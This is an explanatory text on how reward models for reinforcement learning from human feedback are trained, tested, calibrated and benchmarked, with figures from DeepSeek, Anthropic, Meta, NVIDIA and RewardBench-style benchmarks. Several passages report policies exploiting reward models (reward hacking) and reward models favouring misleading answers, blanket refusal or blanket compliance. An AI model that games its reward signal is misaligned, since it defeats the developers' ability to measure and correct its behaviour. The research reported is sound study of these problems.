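Reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of the compute used to build a model. Lambert's December 2026 lecture compares the GPU-hours that three models used for pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text, and for reinforcement learning.

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 0.05 |
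| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 |

Beam comes from Reflection AI and Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines. Lambert estimated the pretraining figure for Inkling 2 Small, because Thinking Machines published how long pretraining took but not how many GPUs it used. The models were also trained on different GPUs, so the ratios are easier to compare than the hours.

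These totals cover all of reinforcement learning and don't show how much went to reward models. Much of the time went to generating responses, and Beam's policy generated more than 100 million. Lambert also points out that GPU-hours don't measure how many operations the chips perform. Reinforcement learning accounts for a smaller share of the operations than of the GPU-hours.

Five per cent of the computing for Beam's reinforcement learning would be about 355,000 GPU-hours, two and a half times what DeepSeek-R1 used for all of its reinforcement learning. By contrast, the cost of an initial set of labels doesn't grow with the length of the run. The $165,000 of labels in the earlier illustration would be about 1% of Beam's computing cost at $2 per GPU-hour.

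The same shift appears across whole companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures Lambert cites, puts post-training and reinforcement learning at 55% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in the last quarter of 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. Pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7% over the same period. The later figures are estimates.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 used rules for reasoning

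DeepSeek used learned rewards quite widely before R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it used fixed rules to score mathematics and code, and a reward model to score creative writing and check whether free-form answers matched a known answer. DeepSeek preferred rules wherever possible because they were harder to manipulate.

DeepSeek stopped using neural reward models for R1's reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining the reward models would have taken a lot of computing and complicated the training process. R1-Zero, the version trained without an initial supervised stage, received rewards only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

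DeepSeek also limited how long it trained the policy against the reward models it kept for general requests. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage, because it found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek's choice therefore had more to do with reliability and the resources needed for retraining than with the resources needed to score responses.

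Some later developers have used learned rewards for reasoning. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a system that used rules for logic, code and instruction following, but a language model to check answers in science and mathematics. In a test of 450 training steps, this model-based checker gave results 2.0% better on average than a standard program for matching mathematical answers. The test was much shorter than R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, so it provides little evidence about whether a policy would eventually learn to exploit the checker.

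For tasks without a known answer, *Step 3.5 Flash* used a judge that compared each response with a fixed reference response and penalised excessive length. DeepSeek switched from scalar reward models to a judge in V4, which probably raised the cost of scoring each response.

### Smaller reward models and no value model

A reward model can be much smaller than the policy it trains. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for its 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the e-commerce company Shopee used an 8-billion-parameter judge to train a policy in the hundred-billion-parameter range. Where a reference answer was available, a response scored 1 if the judge rated it at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise.

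Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that smaller reward models are easier to over-optimise. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but notes that rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the model that applies them.

Dropping the value model saves more than shrinking the reward model. In the estimates above, moving from PPO to GRPO cuts operations per response from 20NT to 12NT and memory from 416 GB to 234 GB. But the policy loses token-by-token feedback and has to generate several responses to each prompt (16 for R1). ReMax, which also has no value model, needs an extra round of generation, according to Sheng and colleagues. Because generating responses is the slowest part of training, training time may fall by less than the number of operations.

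### Scoring while the policy writes

Developers can also score finished responses while the policy is still writing others. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a work on training image generators, gives a formula for the time this saves. If the policy writes K batches, each taking t_g to generate and t_r to score, the saving is:

(K − 1) × min(t_g, t_r)

If eight batches each take 20 seconds to generate and 10 seconds to score, scoring each batch while the next is being generated cuts the total time from 240 seconds to 170. The saving is proportionally greatest when generation and scoring take about the same time. The system also stores the judge's processed instructions and reuses them for every response to save computation.

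Weng and colleagues reduced a training step from 563 seconds to 449 by overlapping scoring with writing, but it still took 43% longer than with rules. Their judge needed 247 seconds and the policy only 156, so some scoring remained after the policy finished writing. A faster judge brought the step down to 337 seconds, 8% longer than with rules, but was less accurate, scoring 78.1 on RewardBench 2 compared with 85.1 for the slower one.

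The 8% figure also leaves out the judge's 16 GPUs. These doubled the number in use, so a step with the faster judge took more than twice as many GPU-hours as one with rules. Several training runs shared the judge, so if they ran at the same time, each accounted for only part of the judge's GPU-hours.

Overlapping reward scoring with other work can slow training when the number of GPUs is fixed. *StageBreaker* (2026) tested this on models that learn from video, where scoring is slow. Reserving some GPUs for the reward model left fewer for everything else, and the reserved GPUs were busy for only 36% of each step. Training was 20–29% slower than when all the models shared the same GPUs.

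Overlapping scoring with writing doesn't change the rewards, as long as every score arrives before the update. Some systems go further and let the policy start its next batch before the update has finished. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a version in which the policy writes responses with parameters that are one update old. This keeps more GPUs busy, but the update then changes a newer policy than the one that wrote the responses. Gao and colleagues, who developed RollPacker, warn that this approach often makes the trained model less accurate and training less stable. They instead group prompts with long responses into separate batches, which helped them train at least twice as fast as with HybridFlow's open-source code.

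### Verifiable rewards and DPO

A fixed check replaces the reward model in training only for qualities that a program can measure. Weng and colleagues extracted 8,887 checkable requirements from about 5,000 prompts, such as a required phrase or number of paragraphs, and left meaning and style to the judge. Adding the checks made the reward more reliable. In a test on 100 prompts with such requirements, the top-ranked response met all of them 69.5% of the time with the checks and 48.0% without.

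Fixed checks also need reliable software. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that runs its checks on separate services, which can fail for reasons unrelated to the response. If a response can't be scored, it gets a reward of zero. If the service is temporarily unavailable, the system tries again so that the policy isn't penalised for a good response.

DPO removes both scoring and response generation from the training loop. For each preference pair, training the policy on the two responses takes 12NT of compute, and running the reference policy on both takes another 4NT. This is 8NT per response, compared with 12NT for GRPO with a scalar reward model. The saving in time is probably larger, because generating responses is slow and DPO skips it. A developer can also compute the reference policy's probabilities once, before training, and then remove that model from memory.

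Hu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, training DPO and PPO's reward model on the same preference data. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the PPO policy's responses beat the supervised model's 63.5% of the time, and the DPO policy's beat them 60.1% of the time. With only 160 prompts, each figure has a standard error of 3.8 points, so the difference could easily be chance. PPO's responses were also about 12% longer, which may have influenced GPT-4's judgments.

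DPO loses the feedback that a reward model gives on new responses. If the policy starts producing a kind of bad response that doesn't appear in the preference pairs, training won't directly make it less likely unless the developer collects and labels new pairs.

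## Accuracy on held-out human comparisons

A long training run against a poor reward model wastes a lot of computing power, so developers test the reward model first. In the simplest test, they set aside some labelled preference pairs before training the reward model, then measure its accuracy, which is the share of these pairs where it gives the preferred response the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%.

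For example, if a labeller preferred the child's version of the moon landing to the technical one, the reward model is correct whenever it scores the child's version higher, whether by 1.7 points or 0.01.

Meta held back 1,000 pairs from each weekly batch of comparisons, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Bai, Jones and colleagues, who trained an early Anthropic assistant, usually held back 5% of their pairs, and 35% when they needed more precise measurements (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). At an accuracy of 70%, a test on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a one-point difference between two reward models could easily be chance.

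### Accuracy by topic, strength of preference and labeller

A reward model's average accuracy can hide a topic on which the model is nearly useless. *DualEval* (2026), which proposes a method for evaluating language models that uses reward models, tested a proprietary reward model and a public one on the same human votes. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each model picked the response that won the human vote.

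| Topic | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9 | 57.3 |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5 | 70.8 |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5 | 65.5 |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2 | 59.6 |

The public model was right on about 62% of all pairs, but it did little better than guessing on code. A developer who saw only the overall figure might use the model to train a coding assistant. The groups are small, however, and the standard error for coding is about 3.5 percentage points.

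Accuracy also depends on how close the two responses are in quality. Meta's labellers recorded how much better they thought the preferred response was. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and the table gives each model's accuracy on its own test set.

| Labeller's view of the preferred response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 94.3 |
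| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| All pairs | 63.2 | 64.5 |

Many of the mistakes behind the 63.2% average were on pairs that the labellers themselves found hard to separate. Meta argues that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the policy. That is plausible early in training, when the policy still writes plenty of bad responses. Later, most of its responses may be good, and the reward model has to choose between them. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly.

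Accuracy figures from different developers are comparable only if they come from the same pairs, because the mix of easy and hard pairs varies. Meta kept pairs on which the labeller was unsure, while Bai and colleagues dropped those with the weakest preference and *DualEval* dropped ties. Dropping either kind of pair should raise accuracy. Meta's helpfulness model was right on 63.2% of Meta's own pairs, 72.0% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and 75.5% of OpenAI's summary pairs.

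Testing a reward model on labellers whose choices were not in its training data shows whether it has learned preferences that other people share. Ouyang and colleagues divided InstructGPT's labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the others. The small drop suggests the reward models had mostly learned preferences common to all the groups. But all these labellers worked from the same instructions, so the drop could be larger for the people who use the finished model.

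### Calibration

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.85 between two scores means a 70% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring response. A reward model is calibrated if labellers do prefer the higher-scoring response in 70% of the pairs with that gap, in 88% of those with a gap of 2, and likewise for other gaps.

Accuracy can't reveal a calibration problem, because doubling every score changes the predicted probabilities but not the rankings.

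Bai and colleagues checked calibration by plotting how often the reward model agreed with the labeller on held-out pairs at each score gap. They also drew the sigmoid curve that a perfectly calibrated model would follow. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons stayed very close to the curve. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident, meaning it was right a little more often than its scores implied.

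A calibrated score also lets developers predict how often people will prefer a new policy's responses to the old policy's. If the new responses score one point higher, people should prefer them about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues trust these predictions only within the range of scores they tested and on responses like those in the training data. When they trained policies towards higher scores, crowdworkers' preferences no longer matched the predictions.

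Researchers often summarize a calibration plot with one number, the expected calibration error. They group the pairs by predicted probability, measure the gap between the average prediction and the actual accuracy in each group, and average these gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a reward model predicts 70% on 600 pairs and is right on 65% of them, and predicts 90% on 400 pairs and is right on 88%. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2, or 3.8 percentage points.

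Developers can often correct poor calibration after training. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real conversations with users, converts each score gap into a probability with this formula:

confidence = sigmoid(a × gap + b)

After a and b were fitted on half of the test pairs, the calibration error on the other half was below 3%. The pairs came from a public benchmark, so the same values of a and b might not suit a developer's own human comparisons.

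Calibration can also be measured on single responses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* measured whether reward models gave accurate probabilities that a response was bad, normal or good. The error was 26.7% for the baseline model and 5.2% for the best of the trained versions, which was also more accurate.

A reward model that is overconfident about code and underconfident about poems may look well calibrated overall, so a single correction for all prompts can hide both errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the right correction differs between kinds of prompt, and that it goes out of date during reinforcement learning because the scores shift as the policy improves.

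### What label noise does to accuracy

Labellers disagree, so even a perfect reward model would not reach 100% accuracy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so careless contractors can't fully explain the disagreement.

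A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose every pair has one correct label and each labeller finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

The solution is p = 0.84, so a perfect reward model would match the labels on 84% of pairs and disagree with them on the rest, where the labels are wrong.

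Now suppose a reward model matches the labels 72% of the time, roughly as InstructGPT's did. Let q be the share of pairs on which it is actually right. It matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so if its mistakes are independent of the labeller's:

0.84q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.72

This gives q = 0.82, so the reward model would be right on 82% of pairs, almost as often as a single labeller. An accuracy of 72% is only 12 points below the highest possible score.

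A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons can be higher than the rate at which labellers agree with each other, because the model learns from many people's choices and their individual mistakes partly cancel out.

Collecting several labels for each test pair reduces the noise. Under the same assumptions, the majority of three labellers is right 93% of the time. The same reward model that scored 72% against single labels would score about 78% against these majority labels.

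### When labellers have different preferences

The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and that people split evenly on the other 54%. Two labellers then agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which again comes to 73%. No reward model can predict an even split better than chance, so the highest possible accuracy is also 73%, and a reward model at 72% would be almost as accurate as these labels allow.

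The same agreement rate can therefore mean a ceiling of 84% or 73%. If labellers are interchangeable and judge independently, any other mix of clear and contested pairs with that agreement rate has a ceiling between the two. A developer needs several labels on each pair to find out where the ceiling lies.

In real data, labellers often disagree about which response in a pair is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair. Labellers disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, even after the researchers excluded pairs with only ties and slight preferences.

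Most of these disagreements were not mistakes. Zhang and colleagues read samples of them and recorded the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair. The level of detail was a likely cause of 38% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second. Errors in the responses, which one labeller might notice and another miss, were a likely cause of 14% and 24%. In other cases the prompt was ambiguous, and each response answered a reasonable reading of it.

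A reward model with 82% accuracy on held-out comparisons gives the higher score to the response the labeller preferred in 82% of pairs. This doesn't mean the model is "right" 82% of the time, because people can prefer different responses without either being mistaken. For example, one parent may want a two-sentence account of the moon landing while another wants a page.

Reward models can also be poorly calibrated on contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork AI on pairs that most labellers had called a tie. It gave its favoured response an average 76% chance of winning, compared with 84% on pairs where the labellers agreed on a winner. Their own reward model, trained on majority votes, gave 66% and 79%. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 58% and 67%, but their standard reward models still scored divided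 pairs much like agreed ones.

Labellers can also make the same mistake, which inflates measured accuracy. Bai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A reward model that learns to score such responses highly will match the test labels, so its errors will count as correct predictions.

### What the test set shares with the training data

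Held-out pairs usually come from the same collection as the training pairs, with the same kinds of prompt, the same labellers and responses from the same models. High accuracy shows that the reward model can predict labellers' preferences on similar data. It is weak evidence that the model will be accurate on prompts from new users or responses from a policy that has changed.

When labellers rank several responses to each prompt, as InstructGPT's did, splitting the pairs at random can make the test too easy. The reward model may have trained on both responses in a test pair, each in a different comparison. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt on the same side of the split prevents this. Ouyang and colleagues were stricter when they evaluated the finished InstructGPT models, using only prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data.

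Using the same labellers for training and testing can hide differences between their choices and what the developer wanted. On about 320 pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The largest reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices better than it predicted the researchers', so it would have scored lower on a test set labelled by the researchers.

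Bai and colleagues also used comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written earlier to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The reward model got 86% of them right, but it was confidently wrong on three, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues suggest it made these mistakes because people had written the responses, while all its training data came from language models.

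A test set also becomes less representative of the policy's responses as the policy improves. Anthropic collected helpfulness comparisons on responses from three sources: its initial model, best-of-n sampling (usually with n = 16) and policies trained with RLHF. The final reward model, trained on all three kinds of data, was 74% accurate on the first, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to good responses becoming harder to tell apart. A developer who kept using the oldest test set would have overestimated the reward model's accuracy on current responses by seven percentage points.

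### Fresh comparisons on current responses

The remedy is to have people compare responses from the current policy. Anthropic did this roughly every week for about five weeks, each time adding the new comparisons to its data and training new reward models and policies. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses more alike, so it collected responses from several versions of the policy at once to keep the comparisons varied.

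To test whether fresh data helped, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on about 44,000 comparisons each, so that dataset size couldn't explain any difference. One used only comparisons of the initial model's responses, and the other used equal parts of all three kinds. They then trained a policy against each reward model with the same settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data.

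Meta also gathered new comparisons from its latest models before each round of training, and warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly without them. It included responses from both the previous and new models, so it could also use the labels to check whether the new model was worse.

A fresh batch is most informative if the developer tests the existing reward model on it before training on any of it. About 900 pairs are enough to measure an accuracy of 70% to within three points, at the usual 95% confidence. At the $2.50 per comparison assumed earlier, they would cost $2,250, far less than a new training set. Meta combined the held-out pairs from all its batches into one test set for its published figures. Reporting the newest batch separately would show more clearly whether the reward model was keeping up.

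Developers can also train a second reward model on held-out comparisons, without collecting new labels. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one while tracking the scores from the other. The two sets of scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policies had begun to exploit it. This method can miss errors that both reward models learned from the same labellers.

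### What developers disclose

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 vary in how much they reveal about these checks. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) plots its judge's results on two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and on an internal validation set, all of which improved steadily during training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a judge built with the same recipe and much of the same data.

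*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the judge for NVIDIA's larger model without giving an accuracy figure. Instead, it describes how the team tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks after each round of RLHF, looked for weaknesses and gathered data to address them. NVIDIA had reason to watch the policy closely because it found that larger policies were more likely to exploit flaws in a reward model, particularly a smaller or weaker one. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) mentions "reward profiling" before reinforcement learning, but its overview of that stage doesn't explain what the team measured.

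Other developers describe how they built a reward model without giving an accuracy figure. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a scalar reward model that Alibaba trained on human preferences for requests without a reference answer. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), a report on a medical language model, describes building expert knowledge into the preference data to reduce reward hacking. The older *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes adding written reasoning to the preference data for the same purpose. Without accuracy figures, readers can't tell how well these precautions worked.

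*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, uses an existing reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2. During RLHF, the team measured the policy's average reward model score on a separate set of prompts every five steps. This shows whether score gains on the training prompts carry over to new ones, but it doesn't test the reward model, because an error that raises scores on the training prompts can also raise them on the new ones.

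Companies may keep such results private, so a missing figure doesn't mean a developer skipped the test. These reports also come mostly from developers of open models, so they are a poor guide to what Anthropic, OpenAI or Google check. Even a published figure is hard to interpret if the test pairs are private, because outsiders can't see how close the responses were or how often the labellers disagreed. Public benchmarks at least let outsiders test different reward models on the same pairs.

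## Public benchmarks for reward models

A public benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and responses with published labels, so anyone can run a reward model on it and compare the result with other people's. Developers use benchmarks to judge new reward models and to choose an existing one instead of training their own.

The simplest benchmark item is a preference pair, which a scalar reward model gets right if it scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. Some judges change their verdict with the order of the responses, so *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test on legal questions, gives them every pair in both orders and averages the two results. A judge that always picks the first response would score 50% under this rule, the same as guessing, but 0% on JudgeBench, which requires both verdicts to be correct.

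### RewardBench

Until 2024, developers mostly compared reward models on the held-out parts of older preference datasets. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, point out that disagreement between labellers limits accuracy on those datasets to somewhere between 60% and 70%, and that several newer datasets had no test set at all. At the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), they built a shared test from pairs with a clear reason to prefer one response, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. It has 2,985 pairs in four categories:

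- Chat (358 pairs) mostly sets a strong language model's response against a weak one's.
- Chat Hard (456) includes trick pairs, in which the rejected response is well written but answers a slightly different question.
- Safety (740) covers dangerous requests that a model should refuse, and harmless ones that merely contain alarming words.
- Reasoning (1,431) sets correct solutions against faulty ones, in mathematics and six programming languages.

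The team tested more than 80 models. Some were chat models trained with DPO, which can also serve as reward models. Their score for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after DPO training to its probability before.

The results for individual groups of pairs were more informative than the averages. *RewardBench* (2024), Ai2's announcement of the benchmark, ranked Starling-RM-34B first. That model was right on 91.9% of the ordinary hard chat pairs but on only 31.3% of one set of trick pairs, where it usually preferred the answer to the wrong question. On safety, UltraRM-13B tended to prefer compliance whatever the request. It chose the refusal in only 18% of pairs about dangerous requests and the helpful response in 94.8% of pairs about harmless ones. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 chat model tended to prefer refusal, with figures of 93.0% and 41.6%.

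Other parts of the test soon became too easy. In the paper, one model already scored 99.4% on Chat, and the best average over the four categories was 90.8%. By October 2024, a 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork AI had reached an average of 93.8%.

### Small errors and attractive formatting

When the chosen response comes from a stronger model than the rejected one, a reward model can do well just by favouring the stronger model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) removed most of this clue by using GPT-4o to write both responses, except for harmful ones, which came from an uncensored model. In one example, the correct response explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave the correct response 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the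 wrong one 4.66.

RM-Bench has about 1,300 prompts, each with a correct and a wrong response. Each response is written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the correct response with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "normal" comparisons, both responses have the same style. The correct response is longer or has more formatting in the three "easy" comparisons, and the wrong response is longer or has more formatting in the three "hard" ones.

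| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-4 Reward, 340B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR Instruct, 10.7B | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork's model had the best average of nearly 40 models, but it did slightly worse than guessing on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is better presented than the right one. It got only 28.4% of those right in mathematics and 30.7% in code. SOLAR, a chat model, did better when the wrong response was the longer one, which suggests that it favors short responses.

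### More than two responses

In best-of-n sampling, a reward model has to find the best of many responses, which is harder than choosing between two. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) added a test of this to pairwise comparisons. Its more than 3,000 prompts come from real conversations with chatbots and cover 37 kinds of request for help and 12 kinds of harmful request. Responses from 14 language models make up over 18,000 pairs and a set of lists. Each list has one winner and at least two losers, and the reward model passes only if it ranks the winner above every loser.

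A reward model fails a list if it makes a single mistake. If it is right on 80% of pairs and its mistakes are independent, it passes 64% of lists with two losers and 51% of lists with three. Lists can also distinguish models that score about the same on pairs. On harmlessness, the scalar model ArmoRM was right on 66.3% of pairs and passed 49.7% of lists, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 66.1% of pairs and passed 29.9% of lists. GPT-4o had the best overall score on RMB, 73.8, and the best scalar model, Starling-RM-34B, scored 71.2.

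*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with separate parts for human preference and correctness. The preference part holds 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous models. The responses come from 20 strong models, and about 55% of the conversations are in English. Frick and colleagues measure a reward model's accuracy on individual votes and whether it ranks the 20 models in the same order as the voters did.

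The correctness part has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 responses from the same language model, and an automatic check has marked each response right or wrong. Frick and colleagues generally left out prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, partly to avoid lucky guesses.

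With 32 responses, Frick and colleagues can simulate best-of-n sampling. If 12 of the 32 are correct, a random choice is right 37.5% of the time. A perfect reward model choosing from four responses drawn at random would be right 87% of the time, because that is how often the four include a correct response. They plot how often a real reward model's choice is correct as the number of responses rises from 1 to 32. On the coding prompts, many of the curves rose and then fell, a sign of over-optimisation.

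Judges can't easily compare 32 responses at once, so the benchmark also has a version in which they compare pairs. Athene-RM-70B, a scalar model, came first with 69%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 68%. With different judging instructions, Claude scored only 59%. A judge's score on any benchmark therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, and a developer who changes the instructions needs to test again.

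### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 combines several of these improvements. Malik and colleagues began with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865, about 70% of which are unpublished requests that people had sent to chatbots. The responses come mainly from 20 language models, because the team found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on. A test with responses from only one or two models could give some reward models an unfair advantage.

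There are six domains:

- Factuality (475 prompts) requires finding the response without factual errors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both checked the responses, and the team dropped the roughly 30% of items on which they disagreed.
- Precise instruction following (160) adds a condition to the request, such as answering without the letter u. A program checks which response satisfies it.
- Math (183) runs from school geometry to college calculus. The team checked every item by hand.
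- Safety (450) contrasts one response that declines a request, at least in part, with three that comply.
- Focus (495) contrasts a relevant response with three that answer altered versions of the question.
- Ties (102) has questions with several right answers.

In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25%. In one Math item, the task is to classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct answer is acute scalene. The three wrong responses all give obtuse, two of them on the grounds that 80° is more than 90°. Suppose a reward model gives the correct response 2.1 and the others 2.3, 1.4 and 0.6. It gets no credit, because a wrong response scored highest. On a benchmark that compares responses in pairs, the same scores would count as two correct comparisons out of three.

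A judge can choose the best of the four responses or rate each one from 1 to 10. Judges often give several responses the same rating, so a correct response earns half a point if it ties for first place with one other, and a third of a point if it ties with two others. Malik and colleagues tried both methods on each judge and reported the better result, which slightly inflates the judges' scores.

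The Ties score measures how a reward model treats equally good answers. One prompt is a request for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven right answers. The first part of the score requires every right answer to outscore every wrong one. The second requires the gap between the right and wrong answers to be larger than the spread among the right answers.

Suppose the scores are 3.0 for red, 2.6 for green, 2.2 for violet and 0.9 for brown, a wrong answer. The reward model passes both parts of the test, because the lowest right answer beats brown by 1.3 and the right answers are only 0.8 apart. If violet scored 1.2 instead, it would still beat brown, but only by 0.3, while red would beat violet by 1.8, so the model would fail the second part. In reinforcement learning, such a reward model would push the policy more strongly towards always answering "red" than away from answering "brown".

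The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The table shows the top five models in the paper, plus Claude Opus 4.

| Reward model | Instructions | Math | Factuality | Ties | Safety | Focus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit, Qwen 72B | 54.4 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 82.1 |
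| LMUnit, Llama 70B | 48.8 | 71.6 | 84.6 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 97.0 | 80.5 |
| PGRM (Databricks) | 50.6 | 74.0 | 79.4 | 88.9 | 92.9 | 94.2 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 76.5 |

Models did worst, by a wide margin, on precise instruction following. Of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, 14 got fewer than half of these items right. Developers can work around this weakness more easily than most, because they can often use a program to check whether a response followed such instructions, as Weng and colleagues did. Apart from the two Gemini models, none scored above 78% on mathematics.

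Small differences between models' scores mean little. The instruction domain has only 160 prompts, so a score of 66.3 has a standard error of nearly 4 points, while the overall average has a standard error of about 1 point. The overall average weights each domain equally, so one instruction prompt has as much influence as three prompts in the Focus domain.

High scores on Safety should also be interpreted with care. The correct response to every Safety item declines in some way, so a reward model could do well simply by rating refusals higher. RewardBench had 250 pairs to detect this.

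Researchers still use the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, which appeared at ICLR in 2026 under the name *RewardEval*. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) uses it for testing, along with RMB and JudgeBench. A collection of benchmark results at Stanford University lists scores for 188 models on RewardEval and labels the benchmark not yet saturated, meaning that the best models still have room to improve.

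The judges in the paper date from 2025, though, and the best of the newer judges that Lai and colleagues tested got over 90% of pairs from RewardBench 2 right. A judge that gets 90% of pairs right would get only about 73% of the original four-way items right, if its errors on the three wrong responses were independent.

### Benchmarks for particular uses

M-RewardBench extends RewardBench to 23 languages. According to *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), performance differed substantially between languages, and translation quality affected the results. A reward model with a high English score may therefore work less well in Korean, though a low Korean score may partly reflect a poor translation.

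Some uses of reward models require benchmark items other than complete text responses. AgentRewardBench tests how well judges assess the series of actions an agent took while using websites. PRMBench tests process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps. A benchmark that labels only complete responses can't show whether a reward model identified where the reasoning went wrong. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on sequences that mix images and text, an area the paper describes as underexplored.

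*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) covers individual users' preferences. Most other benchmarks give each pair of responses a single label, so a reward model that ranks responses the same way for everyone can do well on them, even if many users would disagree with its rankings.

### Test prompts in the training data

A benchmark score can be misleading if the reward model trained on the test items. In the best-documented case, the RewardBench team told Skywork AI that about 5,000 of the prompts used to train its first reward models might overlap with the benchmark (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Skywork-Reward*).

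The prompts had been copied unintentionally. They came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset built by giving Llama 3.1 405B only the opening of a conversation and having it write the user's request. The RewardBench team suspects that Llama had seen the test prompts during training and reproduced them. Many of the prompts had long been public, because RewardBench had taken them from other datasets.

The team's detection program looks for runs of at least seven words in common. It found overlaps in other popular datasets too.

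| Training dataset | Training prompts that overlap | RewardBench prompts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, original | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, cleaned | 445 | 460 |

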